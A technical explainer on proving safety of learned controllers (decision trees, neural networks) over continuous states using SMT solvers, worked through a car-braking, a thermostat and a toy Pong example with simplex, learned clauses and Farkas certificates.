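# Verifying Learned Controllers on Continuous State Spaces with Satisfiability Solvers over Linear Inequalities

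## Why a controller with continuous states cannot be checked state by state

Formal verification of learned controllers means trying to prove mathematically that a controller produced by machine learning will never steer its system into failure. Engineers usually train these controllers with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and adjusts itself to raise the score. Because the score is an average over the runs that took place, a controller can have a nearly perfect score and still fail from a starting position that no run included.

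König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, found that a controller's score was a poor guide to what they could prove about it. They trained controllers for CartPole, a standard task in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright, and then tried to prove that the pole stays up for 200 time steps. They could not prove this for any controller with a near-maximal score, and for one of them the proof reached only step 27. Their checker makes conservative estimates, so a proof that stops at step 27 does not mean that the pole falls at step 28.

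When linear formulas describe both the controller and the system, an engineer can try to prove safety with an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver. The engineer writes the safety claim as linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not", and the solver decides whether any values of the variables make the formula true. Running the controller from every possible starting state is more direct, and it works for systems with few enough states.

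### The terms, with a car as the example

Suppose a car is following another on a motorway, and an assistance system decides once a second whether to brake. The *state* is the vector of real numbers that describes the system at one moment, here the gap *d* to the car ahead in metres and the closing speed *c* in metres per second. The *controller*, or policy, is the function that maps a state to an action. In this example, the controller brakes if the gap is at most 20 metres and otherwise does nothing, and braking immediately reduces the closing speed by 3 metres per second. The controller and car together form the *closed loop*, in which each action produces the next state, which the controller receives a second later.

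A *property* is the statement to be proved for every allowed starting state. For the car, it could be that if the gap starts between 10 and 50 metres and the closing speed starts between 0 and 12 metres per second, the gap one second later is at least 1 metre.

A *linear inequality* compares a weighted sum of variables with a constant, as in *d* − 2*c* ≥ 0, which holds when the gap would take at least two seconds to close. A *polyhedron* is the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities. The car's starting region is a rectangle, which is a polyhedron with one inequality for each side. Adding *d* − 2*c* ≥ 0 would cut off a corner.

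A function is *piecewise linear* if finitely many polyhedra cover the state space and the function is linear on each of them, where "linear" allows a constant term. Income tax with brackets is one example. The car's next gap is another. It equals *d* − *c* + 3 when *d* ≤ 20, because the brakes are on, and *d* − *c* when *d* > 20.

### A claim about infinitely many starts

König and colleagues write the kind of safety property that concerns them as

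∀ s₀ ∈ S₀ ∀ t ≤ n: s_t ∈ S_safe,

where S₀ is the set of allowed starts, s_t is the state after t steps and n is the horizon, the number of steps that the proof covers. In words: from every allowed start, at every step up to the horizon, the state is safe. A single failing start refutes this. No number of successful starts establishes it, which is why Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, hold that testing alone cannot rule out failures.

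When a system has a finite number of states, a computer can check each one. Model checking, a long-established technique for software, does this. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), a model checker explores every possible execution of a discrete model and either confirms that the model meets the specification or returns an execution that violates it.

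When coordinates are real-valued, there are infinitely many states, so a controller cannot be checked by running it from each one. Suppose a state has five coordinates, as in a simplified game of Pong with two numbers for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle. A grid with 100 values per coordinate has 100⁵ = 10¹⁰ starting states. At a million simulated runs a second, a computer can test them all in under three hours, but these ten billion points have zero volume in the state space. Between any two neighbouring grid points lie infinitely many untested states, and a run from one grid point does not by itself imply anything about them.

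A computer can represent only finitely many states, but there are still too many to check one by one. Five 64-bit numbers have 2³²⁰ bit patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁶. A machine that tried a billion billion patterns a second would need roughly 10⁷⁸ seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

Enumeration becomes exact if the designer rounds the controller's inputs to a coarse grid. In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) added a rounding step in front of neural networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network then receives only one of 32 distances, 41 values for each of two angles and 4 for each of two speeds. That makes 860,672 possible inputs, and evaluating the larger of their two networks on all of them took 0.866 seconds. This leaves no gaps, because the network never receives a value between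 grid points. The proof covers only the controller with the rounding step, and only its single decisions, while the aircraft still move through continuous positions. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) extends the idea to the closed loop by rounding the state of the whole system and working backwards from the unsafe states.

### Filling the gaps between grid points

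Enumerating states can be sound without rounding the controller's inputs, but it requires a bound on how fast the system's behaviour can change from one state to the next.

Let g be a function of the state for which g(s) ≤ 0 means that s meets the requirement. Suppose that g changes by at most L per unit of distance:

|g(s) − g(p)| ≤ L · ‖s − p‖ for all states s and p.

A function g is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if its values at any two states differ by at most L times the distance between them. If the requirement is g(s) ≤ 0 at every state s, it can be verified using a grid fine enough that every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point. Each grid point p must meet the stricter condition g(p) ≤ −Lτ. Then g(s) ≤ g(p) + Lτ ≤ 0 for every state s within τ of p, so finitely many checks cover the whole region.

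Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) prove a theorem of this form in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*. Their property is stability, meaning that the system settles at a goal state. They certify it with a Lyapunov function v, an energy-like quantity that must fall at every step. At the grid points, they require v to fall by more than L_Δv · τ, where the constant L_Δv combines the steepness of v, the system and the controller. Because they learn the system model from data, their guarantee holds only with high probability.

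The proof is valid only if L is a true upper bound. *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (2026), which applies the same tightened check to the power supply of electric railways, uses an estimated constant. If the true value is larger than the estimate, the neighbourhoods no longer cover the gaps, and the proof does not hold for every state.

The drawback of this method is the number of grid points it needs. Suppose the region has width 1 in each coordinate, L is 10, and the system meets its requirement everywhere by a margin of 0.1. Then τ can be 0.01. If we measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, grid points can be 0.02 apart, which makes 50 per coordinate. Two coordinates need 2,500 checks, and five need 312.5 million, which take about five minutes at a million checks a second. Ten coordinates need roughly 10¹⁷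 checks, which would take about 3,000 years at the same rate. Each additional coordinate multiplies the number of checks by 50. Halving the margin multiplies the number of checks for five coordinates by 32.

Berkenkamp and colleagues concede that their check "suffers from the curse of dimensionality", the usual name for this growth. Better grids help only in part. Siegelmann, Paganini and Mallada (2026), in *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions*, certify stability from simulated trajectories, and the number they need grows as M^d · log(R/ε), where R is the radius of the region, ε is the radius of a small excluded ball around the goal, and d is the number of coordinates. Shrinking the ball therefore requires few extra trajectories, but the number still grows exponentially with d, and the base M grows as the convergence rate to be certified approaches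 the system's true rate.

When only the constant L and the function's values at the tested points are known, choosing the test points more cleverly cannot prevent the number of tests from growing exponentially with the dimension. *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (2025) shows this for the related problem of finding a function's lowest or highest value, where a plain grid search already achieves the optimal number of evaluations and that number is exponential in the dimension. *High Dimensional Optimization through the Lens of Machine Learning* (2021) explains why with an imagined opponent who places the minimum in whichever grid cell the search examines last. The same argument applies to verification if the opponent places a failure there instead.

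The person verifying a learned controller has its complete formula, including every threshold and weight, so a method that analyzes the formula can use far more information than L alone.

### Where the controller jumps

The bound L does not exist for decision trees, a common type of controller. A decision tree chooses an action through a sequence of yes-or-no questions. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, by Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, studies trees in which each question compares one coordinate with a constant and each path ends in a leaf that holds one action. The car's braking rule is such a tree, with the single question "is *d* ≤ 20?".

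At a gap of exactly 20 metres, the controller brakes and the next gap is 23 − *c*. At a gap one millimetre longer, it does not brake and the next gap is 20.001 − *c*. The outcomes differ by almost 3 metres, about 3,000 times the difference between the states. For states a micrometre apart on either side of the split, the ratio is about 3 million, and it grows without limit as the states get closer. We therefore cannot infer anything about a state at 20.01 metres from a grid point at 19.99, however fine the grid. Berkenkamp and colleagues exclude such cases from their theorem by assuming that the controller is Lipschitz continuous.

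Within one leaf of the tree, the action is constant and a bound may well hold. A verifier can therefore divide the state space along the tree's splits and check each piece separately. Schilling and colleagues do this with sets of states, dividing a set wherever a split crosses it. Grid points are mostly unnecessary once the verifier works with regions.

### Ten minutes of enumeration against four seconds of algebra

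In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) ran an enumerative check and an algebraic check on the same problem. The system was again a pole on a cart, with four coordinates (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity). The controller was a three-node decision tree with a linear function at each leaf. To verify stability, they had to find a region of starting states from which the system settles at the goal.

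The algebraic method took 3.9 seconds to verify a region that includes every state whose four coordinates all lie within 0.03 of the goal. After more than ten minutes, the enumerative method, similar to that of Berkenkamp and colleagues, had verified a region with 10⁻¹⁵ of that volume. Part of this ratio is the effect of dimension. If the two regions had the same shape, the smaller would be about 1/5,600 as wide in each of the four directions. A likely cause of the rest is that the required decrease of the Lyapunov function shrinks to zero at the goal. The grid's margin for error shrinks with it, so the grid must become finer and finer near the goal.

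Sum-of-squares optimization outperformed enumeration in the comparison by Bastani and colleagues. It searches for a way to write a polynomial as a sum of squared terms. Squares are never negative, so finding such a sum proves an inequality for all states at once. The method needs polynomial dynamics, so they used a polynomial approximation of the cart and pole. Their result is strong evidence against enumeration, though only for one controller and one enumerative program. It is not evidence about the speed of SMT solvers, because sum-of-squares optimization is a different technique.

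### Regions in place of points, and a negated question

Neither the algebraic method nor an SMT solver checks states one at a time. In a piecewise-linear closed loop, the state space divides into finitely many polyhedra, and a single linear formula gives the next state everywhere in each one, so the polyhedron is the natural unit to check.

The car example shows how little work this can take. The property is that, from every allowed start, the next gap is at least 1 metre. Its negation is that, from some allowed start, the next gap is less than 1 metre. Checking the negation requires considering only two polyhedra.

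- Where *d* ≤ 20, such a start would need *d* − *c* + 3 < 1. But *d* is at least 10 and *c* at most 12, so *d* − *c* + 3 is at least 1. No such start exists.
- Where *d* > 20, it would need *d* − *c* < 1. But *d* − *c* is greater than 20 − 12 = 8. No such start exists here either.

The two contradictions prove the property for all of the infinitely many starting states. If the closing speed can go up to 13, the first case has a solution at *d* = 10 and *c* = 13, where the next gap is 0. The search for a violation has then found a collision and the exact starting state that leads to it.

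The claim "every start is safe" is false exactly when "some start is unsafe" is true. SMT solvers mostly handle formulas without "for all", searching for one set of values that makes the formula true, so negating the claim puts it in a form they can handle. A formula is *satisfiable* if some assignment of values makes it true and *unsatisfiable* if none does. Bastani and colleagues state that their Pong controller is correct if and only if the negated property is unsatisfiable. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) applies this equivalence to longer horizons by "unrolling" the system, which means giving the formula a separate copy of the state for each time step and linking each copy to the next through the dynamics.

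If the solver returns "satisfiable", it also returns a *counterexample*, which is a starting state and the trajectory from it that violates the property. An engineer can replay the trajectory in a simulator to look for the cause. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no start in the region violates the property within the horizon, given the dynamics in the formula. This is a proof about the model, and it applies to the real car only as far as the braking rule and the figure of 3 metres per second describe that car. A solver can also run out of time or memory before it determines whether a violation exists.

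Checking polyhedra instead of individual states may well still be infeasible, because the number of polyhedra can grow exponentially too. König and colleagues note that a decision tree with L leaves splits a set of starting states into at most L parts at every step. With 16 leaves and ten steps, that allows up to 16¹⁰, or about a trillion, sequences of leaves. Schilling and colleagues prove that verifying decision-tree controllers over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete even for very simple dynamics, so no known method is fast in every case. The exponential growth now comes from the number of branches and steps instead of the fineness of the grid. Most of these sequences are impossible, though, and a single contradiction between two inequalities can eliminate millions of them at once.

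## A thermostat controller: how the solver decides a formula of linear inequalities

Consider a thermostat controller, constructed for illustration, with numbers simple enough to check by hand. The state is the room temperature x in degrees Celsius, which starts anywhere from 18 to 22. The controller is a decision tree with two leaves: it turns the heater on if x ≤ 20 and off otherwise. If x′ is the temperature one step later, the closed loop is

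x′ = 0.9x + 4 when x ≤ 20 (heater on),

x′ = 0.9x + 1 when x > 20 (heater off).

In each step, the temperature moves a tenth of the way towards 40 degrees if the heater is on, and a tenth of the way towards 10 degrees if it is off. The property to prove is that x′, the temperature after one step, is between 18 and 22 degrees for every allowed starting temperature.

### Four branches and four contradictions

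As with the car, the solver receives the negated property, which claims that some allowed start leads out of the range:

18 ≤ x ≤ 22

and ((x ≤ 20 and x′ = 0.9x + 4) or (x > 20 and x′ = 0.9x + 1))

and (x′ < 18 or x′ > 22).

The formula contains two "or"s, one between the leaves of the tree and one between the two ways of failing. Choosing one side of each "or" gives four branches. Every branch is a *conjunction*, a list of equations and inequalities joined only by "and".

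- Heater on, too cold: x is at least 18, so x′ is at least 0.9 · 18 + 4 = 20.2. It cannot be below 18.
- Heater on, too hot: x is at most 20, so x′ is at most 0.9 · 20 + 4 = 22. It cannot be above 22.
- Heater off, too cold: x is above 20, so x′ is above 0.9 · 20 + 1 = 19. It cannot be below 18.
- Heater off, too hot: x is at most 22, so x′ is at most 0.9 · 22 + 1 = 20.8. It cannot be above 22.

All four branches are contradictory, so the negated formula is unsatisfiable and the property holds for every starting temperature. It holds with no margin, because a starting temperature of exactly 20 degrees leads to exactly 22.

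### One step that covers all later steps

The formula describes a single step, but refuting it proves that a temperature starting between 18 and 22 stays there forever. After each step the temperature is still in the range the proof assumes, so the proof applies again to the next step. The interval from 18 to 22 is therefore an *inductive invariant*, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside.

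In general, the invariant can differ from both the starting region and the safe region. An engineer who wants a proof for all time needs a set I that meets three conditions:

- every allowed start is in I,
- every state in I is safe,
- from every state in I, the next state is also in I.

If linear inequalities describe all the sets, the solver can check each condition by searching for a state that violates it. For the thermostat, the starting region, the safe region and I are the same interval, so only the last condition needs checking. The resulting proof covers any number of steps, but it assumes that the two formulas for x′ hold at every step, and an open window would change them.

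### A threshold of 20.01

A learning algorithm sets a decision tree's threshold from data, so the threshold need not be a round number. Suppose training sets the thermostat's threshold to 20.01. The heater now stays on for starting temperatures above 20 and up to 20.01, all of which lead to an overshoot. For example, from x = 20.01 the next temperature is 0.9 · 20.01 + 4 = 22.009.

Testing could easily miss this. The whole-number starts 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 lead to 20.2, 21.1, 22, 19.9 and 20.8, which are all in range. The faulty starts span a length of 0.01 in an interval of length 4, so a start drawn uniformly at random has a 1 in 400 chance of exposing the fault. The probability that 100 random starts all miss it is (399/400)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.78. A tester would need about 1,200 random starts for a 95% chance of finding it.

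The width of the faulty interval makes no difference to the solver. Three of the four branches remain contradictory. In the "heater on, too hot" branch, x can now reach 20.01, so x′ can reach 22.009, and the inequality x′ > 22 has solutions. The solver returns one of them as a counterexample.

The engineer can then move the threshold back to 20 or ask whether a slightly higher limit is acceptable. The interval from 18 to 22.009 is an inductive invariant of the faulty controller, because the next temperature is between 20.2 and 22.009 with the heater on and between 19.009 and 20.809 with it off. The temperature therefore never exceeds the original limit by more than 0.009 degrees.

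A system can fail an induction check even if it stays safe from the starts that matter. Suppose the faulty thermostat only ever starts between 20.9 and 21 degrees. Over the next four steps, the temperature lies between 19.81 and 19.9, then 21.82 and 21.92, then 20.64 and 20.72, then 19.58 and 19.65. These temperatures are all in range, but the one-step check on the whole interval from 18 to 22 still produces a counterexample such as 20.005. The thermostat does fail if it starts at 20.005, but none of these runs reaches that temperature within four steps. To prove that the thermostat stays in range for four steps from these starts, the engineer could look for a smaller invariant or check the four steps directly.

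### Inequalities as true-or-false variables

Listing the branches works when there are only four. For larger formulas, SMT solvers divide the work between two programs. A *SAT solver* handles true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not". A *theory solver* handles the arithmetic, and only has to decide conjunctions of inequalities. This arrangement is called DPLL(T). DPLL stands for Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, whose search procedure SAT solvers build on, and T stands for the theory.

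The standard theory solver for linear inequalities comes from *A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)* (Dutertre and de Moura, 2006), which adapted the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear optimization. *Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT* (King, Barrett and Dutertre, 2013) described this adaptation as the core of linear reasoning in nearly every leading SMT solver, including Z3, Yices, CVC4 and MathSAT.

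The method begins by giving a name to every weighted sum in the formula. The thermostat needs one new variable:

s = x′ − 0.9x.

The heater-on equation becomes s = 4 and the heater-off equation becomes s = 1. After this step, the formula compares only single variables with constants, apart from the equation that defines s, which is always true. The solver also splits each equation into two inequalities, so that s = 4 becomes s ≤ 4 and s ≥ 4. The negated property then reads:

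- x ≥ 18, and x ≤ 22
- if x ≤ 20, then s ≤ 4 and s ≥ 4
- if x > 20, then s ≤ 1 and s ≥ 1
- x′ < 18 or x′ > 22.

Each comparison, such as x ≤ 20, is an *atom*. The SAT solver replaces every atom with a true-or-false variable, for example p for x ≤ 20, q for s ≤ 4 and r for x′ > 22. It then works only with these variables, so it can set p and r both to true without checking whether x ≤ 20 and x′ > 22 can hold together.

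The SAT solver searches by guessing a value for one variable and working out what the formula then forces. If it guesses that x ≤ 20 is true, the second line forces s ≤ 4 and s ≥ 4 to be true. When nothing more follows, it guesses again. *Effective Algorithms for the Satisfiability of Quantifier-Free Formulas* (King, 2014) describes how the solver CVC4 interleaves this search with arithmetic. CVC4 must call the theory solver before answering "satisfiable", and it can also call it before each new guess. These earlier calls can expose a contradiction before the SAT solver has assigned the rest of the variables.

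### The simplex check

The theory solver keeps a current value for each of x, x′ and s. These values always satisfy the equation s = x′ − 0.9x, and the solver searches for values that also satisfy all the bounds. The variable alone on the left of the equation is called *basic*, and its value follows from the other two, which are called *nonbasic*. The solver always keeps the nonbasic variables within their bounds, so only the basic variable can be out of range.

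To repair a basic variable that is out of range, the solver looks for a nonbasic variable that still has room to move in a direction that would bring the basic variable back toward its range. It then *pivots*, rearranging the equation so that the two variables swap places, and sets the out-of-range variable to the bound it violated. If no such nonbasic variable exists, the bounds contradict each other.

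All values in the thermostat formula start at 0. The bound x ≥ 18 raises x to 18, which makes s equal to 0 − 0.9 · 18 = −16.2. The SAT solver then guesses "heater on", which adds the bounds x ≤ 20, s ≤ 4 and s ≥ 4.

The value of s, −16.2, is below its lower bound of 4, so s has to rise. Lowering x would raise s, but x is already at its minimum of 18, so the solver raises x′, which has no bounds yet. It pivots s with x′, which gives x′ = s + 0.9x, and sets s to 4. The values are now x = 18, s = 4 and x′ = 20.2. They satisfy every bound so far and describe an ordinary step of the thermostat.

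The SAT solver next guesses x′ > 22. Because simplex works with "at least" and "at most", the theory solver records this as x′ ≥ 22 + δ, where δ stands for a positive number too small to matter elsewhere. The current x′ of 20.2 is too low. It could rise if s or x rose, but s is at its maximum of 4. Only x has room, between 18 and 20, so the solver pivots x′ with x. The equation becomes

x = (10/9)x′ − (10/9)s.

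Setting x′ to 22 + δ and keeping s at 4 gives x = 20 + (10/9)δ, which is slightly above the limit of 20. The solver can lower x only by lowering x′ or raising s, but x′ is already at its minimum and s is at its maximum, so the branch is contradictory.

Simplex could in principle keep returning to the same arrangement of the equations and never finish. Dutertre and de Moura prevent this by numbering the variables and always choosing the lowest-numbered candidate (Bland's rule), and they prove that the check then always terminates.

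### Learning from a contradiction

At this point, six bounds are in force: x ≥ 18, x ≤ 22, x ≤ 20, s ≤ 4, s ≥ 4 and x′ > 22. The contradiction needs only three of them, and the solver can read these off the last equation. They are the limit that x exceeds and the two bounds that prevent x from moving: x ≤ 20, s ≤ 4 and x′ > 22. The theory solver reports that these cannot all be true, and the SAT solver adds this to the formula as a new *clause*, a list of statements joined by "or":

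not (x ≤ 20) or not (s ≤ 4) or not (x′ > 22).

In the SAT solver's letters, this is "not p or not q or not r". This clause expresses the arithmetic result in pure logic, so the SAT solver will never again try making p, q and r all true, whatever values the other variables have.

The SAT solver then *backtracks*, undoing its guess that x′ > 22 while keeping "heater on". The new clause forces x′ ≤ 22, and the last line of the formula then forces x′ < 18. The theory solver removes the old bound on x′ and restores the last values that passed a check, x = 18, s = 4 and x′ = 20.2. Lowering x′ to just under 18 reduces x to about 15.56, below its bound of 18. Raising x again would require a larger x′ or a smaller s, and their bounds rule out both, so x ≥ 18, s ≥ 4 and x′ < 18 cannot all hold.

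Both ways of failing are now impossible with the heater on, so the SAT solver combines the clauses and derives x > 20, which turns the heater off and forces s = 1. The theory solver finds values that satisfy these bounds, x = 21⅓ and x′ = 20.2. Guessing x′ > 22 would require x > 23.33, which contradicts x ≤ 22. The remaining option, x′ < 18, would require x < 18.89, which contradicts x > 20. There are no guesses left to undo, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". The proof took four contradictions and two pivots.

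The contradictions are useful because they are short. A cruder solver could report that all six bounds conflict, but the resulting clause would exclude fewer combinations. Dutertre and de Moura prove that their explanations are minimal, meaning that dropping any one bound removes the conflict. When they compared their earlier solvers, those that produced minimal explanations performed much better.

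Backtracking also takes little computation. Older solvers added an equation whenever the SAT solver asserted an inequality and removed it when the SAT solver backtracked, and the removal could require a pivot. In the 2006 method, the set of equations is fixed from the start and only the bounds change. To backtrack, the solver restores the old bounds from a list. It does not undo the pivots, because rearranging an equation does not change its solutions.

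A practical solver would probably need fewer guesses for the thermostat. Once "heater on" fixes s at 4 and limits x to between 18 and 20, the equation x′ = s + 0.9x implies that x′ is between 20.2 and 22. The theory solver can pass these bounds to the SAT solver, which immediately rules out both x′ < 18 and x′ > 22. Dutertre and de Moura call this bound refinement. It can miss consequences that depend on several equations, but finding every consequence took too much computation in their tests with an earlier solver.

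They compared the new method with existing solvers on 1,343 benchmark problems, some with integer variables, with a limit of one hour per problem. Their prototype solved 1,281, while the best of the other general-purpose solvers, their own Yices, solved 1,114. The prototype found 869 problems unsatisfiable, which is the result required for a safety proof.

### Giving the infinitesimal a value

The solver has to distinguish "above 22" from "at least 22". In the thermostat example, x′ never exceeds 22, but the claim that it always stays below 22 is false because a start at exactly 20 leads to exactly 22. The negations of these two claims differ only in whether they contain x′ > 22 or x′ ≥ 22, and only the formula with x′ ≥ 22 is satisfiable.

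Dutertre and de Moura use the fact that a finite set of linear inequalities, some of them strict, has a solution exactly when, for some positive number δ, it still has one after every "greater than 0" is changed to "at least δ". The solver does not need a value for δ during the search. It stores each value as a pair (c, k), which stands for c + kδ, and compares pairs by c, using k only to break ties. In the correct thermostat, x reaches 20 + (10/9)δ, which is stored as (20, 10/9). The limit is stored as (20, 0), so x exceeds it because 10/9 is greater than 0.

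With the threshold at 20.01, the solver carries out the same pivots and arrives at the same values: x = 20 + (10/9)δ, s = 4 and x′ = 22 + δ. This time the limit on x is 20.01. Since 20 is less than 20.01, the bound holds whatever the second numbers are, and the solver has found a counterexample. It still has to turn the counterexample into ordinary numbers, so it needs a δ small enough that 20 + (10/9)δ is at most 20.01. This gives

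δ ≤ (20.01 − 20) / (10/9) = 0.009.

Every positive δ up to 0.009 gives a real failure. For example, δ = 0.009 gives the start x = 20.01 and the next temperature 22.009, and δ = 0.0045 gives the start x = 20.005 and the next temperature 22.0045.

King points out that choosing δ takes more care when a formula requires two quantities to differ. Suppose the solver has x = 4 + δ and y = 5 − δ, and the formula requires x ≠ y. Setting δ to ½ makes both equal to 4.5. To avoid this, King sorts all the relevant values and computes a range for δ that preserves their order.

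### A refutation that anyone can check by addition

A counterexample is easy to check, because an engineer can put the starting temperature into the formulas. An answer of "unsatisfiable" comes with a similarly simple check, which does not depend on how the solver found it. For the "heater on, too hot" branch, write the three conflicting bounds with zero on the right:

s − 4 ≤ 0

x − 20 ≤ 0

22 − x′ < 0.

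Multiply the middle line by 0.9 and add all three. The left side is

s + 0.9x − x′ − 4 − 18 + 22.

The variables cancel because s = x′ − 0.9x, and the constants add up to 0. The sum is therefore 0 < 0, which is false. Multiplying true inequalities by positive numbers and adding them always gives another true inequality, so at least one of the original lines must be false.

The same weights refute all four branches: 1 for the bound on s, 0.9 for the bound on x, and 1 for the bound on x′.

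| Branch | Contradictory bounds | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Heater on, too hot | s ≤ 4, x ≤ 20, x′ > 22 | 0 < 0 |
| Heater on, too cold | s ≥ 4, x ≥ 18, x′ < 18 | 2.2 < 0 |
| Heater off, too hot | s ≤ 1, x ≤ 22, x′ > 22 | 1.2 < 0 |
| Heater off, too cold | s ≥ 1, x > 20, x′ < 18 | 1 < 0 |

The number on the left of each sum is the safety margin in degrees. With the heater on, for example, the next temperature is at least 20.2, which is 2.2 degrees above the lower limit. The margin in the top row is 0, so raising the threshold by any amount breaks the property. With a threshold of 20.01, the same sum gives −0.009 < 0, which is true and therefore not a contradiction.

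*Farkas' lemma* guarantees that such weights exist. If a finite list of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them with nonnegative weights cancels all the variables and leaves a false statement about numbers. King proves a version that covers strict inequalities and matches the way the solver stores its bounds.

Simplex produces the weights as a by-product. When the solver reached the contradiction, its equation was x = (10/9)x′ − (10/9)s. The coefficients have absolute values of 1 for x and 10/9 for x′ and s, and multiplying these by 0.9 gives the weights 0.9, 1 and 1. King notes that a solver can pass such sums to a separate proof checker. For a complete proof, the checker also has to confirm the logical steps that combine the four contradictions into one answer.

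The addition has to be exact because the constants in the top row cancel to 0, and a slight rounding error could make a contradiction look like a solution, or the reverse. SMT solvers based on this method therefore calculate with fractions.

### How the cost grows

A conjunction of linear inequalities can be decided in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Leonid Khachiyan proved this in 1979 with the ellipsoid method. Simplex lacks this guarantee because the number of pivots can be exponential on specially constructed problems, although King shows that a single pivot takes polynomial time and that the fractions do not become unmanageably long.

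In practice, the choice of pivots greatly affects the solver's speed. King, Barrett and Dutertre report that Bland's rule converges very slowly on hard problems. Most solvers instead prefer the variable that appears in the fewest equations. This is usually faster but can cycle forever, so they switch to Bland's rule after a set number of pivots. King, Barrett and Dutertre propose a variant of simplex that reduces the total amount by which variables violate their bounds, whereas the standard method repairs one variable and may make others worse. They also found that checking every equation for a contradiction after each pivot, instead of only the equation under repair, made CVC4 46% faster on a standard set of problems.

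Formulas that mix "and" with "or" are harder. Deciding them is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on all of them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. There are two parts to this claim:

- The problem is at least as hard as SAT, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Any SAT formula becomes a formula of linear inequalities if each true-or-false variable turns into an atom such as z ≤ 0, with a separate real variable z for each.
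- The problem is no harder than NP allows. If someone supplies the right truth value for every atom, a computer can check the logic quickly, and what remains is a conjunction, which takes polynomial time.

This result is specific to linear inequalities over real numbers. SMT solvers also accept other theories, and King notes that many of these are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can settle every formula.

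Without an inductive invariant, the engineer must unroll the system over T steps, with a copy of x and s for each step, which multiplies the "or"s. The formula grows only in proportion to T, but a closed loop with k linear pieces has up to k^T sequences of pieces. Each ReLU unit in a neural network increases k by adding a two-way choice.

The thermostat has two pieces, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 on-off sequences over 10 steps and about 1.07 billion over 30. Almost all of them are impossible. After a step with the heater on, the temperature is at least 20.2, so the heater must be off in the next step. The heater also can't be off for three steps in a row, because the temperature at the beginning would have to be above 22.35. Only 28 of the 1,024 sequences obey both rules, and only 7,739 of the 1.07 billion.

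A solver can derive such rules as learned clauses. For the first two steps, the bounds x₀ ≥ 18, s₀ ≥ 4 and x₁ ≤ 20 cannot all hold, because x₀ ≥ 18 and s₀ ≥ 4 imply x₁ ≥ 20.2. The resulting clause rules out every sequence that begins with the heater on twice. Over 30 steps, that is a quarter of all sequences, or about 268 million. The solver needs further clauses for later steps, and a given problem may not have clauses that rule out so many sequences. If k pieces can follow one another in any order, the actual number of cases may be close to k^T.

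An inductive invariant avoids this growth because the solver only has to check one step. For the thermostat, refuting four branches proves the property for any number of steps, while refuting 7,739 sequences proves it only for 30.

### Faster search, but no proofs of safety

SAT-based search is hard to spread over many processors because each learned clause affects what the solver should try next. *Continuous Optimization for Satisfiability Modulo Theories on Linear Real Arithmetic* (Cen, Ebler and Fong, 2026) replaces this search with a method that could run on graphics processors. The program, FourierSMT, turns the formula into a numerical function and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the variables in the direction that lowers the function fastest.

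In this method, each constraint contributes −1 if it is true and +1 if it is false, multiplied by a positive weight. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the lowest possible total is minus the sum of the weights. At first the gradient is useless for the real-valued variables, because an atom such as x ≤ 20 jumps from true to false at 20 and is flat everywhere else. FourierSMT therefore adds random noise to the variables and averages over it. At x = 20.5, with noise of standard deviation 1, the atom is true about 31% of the time. That percentage rises as x falls, so the gradient now shows which way to move x. FourierSMT gradually reduces the noise until it recovers the original formula.

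Cen and colleagues report that FourierSMT was up to eight times faster than leading SMT solvers on scheduling and placement problems with up to 10,000 variables and 700,000 constraints. In such problems, the user wants a solution and usually expects one to exist.

FourierSMT cannot prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, so it answers only "satisfiable" or "unknown". Before it answers "satisfiable", it tests its final values against the original constraints, which makes that answer reliable. If the test fails, there may be no solution, or gradient descent may have stopped at a local minimum, a point lower than its surroundings but not the lowest overall. For the thermostat with a threshold of 20, the negated property has no solution, so "unknown" is the only correct answer the program can give.

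With a threshold of 20.01, FourierSMT could in principle find the overshoot. The benchmark results are weak evidence that it would, because the faulty starts occupy only 1/400 of the range and noise much wider than that would blur them. Gradient search may be useful for looking for failures in formulas too large for a standard solver, but proving that no failures exist still requires a solver that can refute every branch.

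## Toy Pong: a decision tree that played well and still had a losing start

The thermostat example had one state variable and a tree with a single question. Bastani and colleagues applied the same method to a simplified version of the video game Pong. This example had five state variables and a tree that a learning algorithm had built.

In this game, a ball bounces around a screen 30 units wide and 20 units high. It rebounds from the top and both sides without losing speed, and the player slides a paddle along the bottom to keep it in play. There is no opponent. The game ends if the ball reaches the bottom without hitting the paddle.

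The state is (x, y, v_x, v_y, x_p), where (x, y) is the ball's position, (v_x, v_y) is its velocity in units per time step, and x_p is the position of the paddle's centre. The paddle extends L = 4 units to each side of its centre. At each step the controller chooses left, right or stay. Both velocity components lie between −2 and 2, and the vertical speed is always greater than 1.

### From a neural network to 31 nodes

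Bastani and colleagues first trained a neural network to play, then used their algorithm VIPER to turn it into a decision tree. VIPER fits a tree to the network's choices and lets the tree play. It then adds the network's choice in every state the tree reached to the training data and fits a new tree. VIPER gives more weight to states where the worst action would lead to a much worse result than the best one, which keeps the trees small. On the Atari version of Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while an older method without the weighting needed 7,967.

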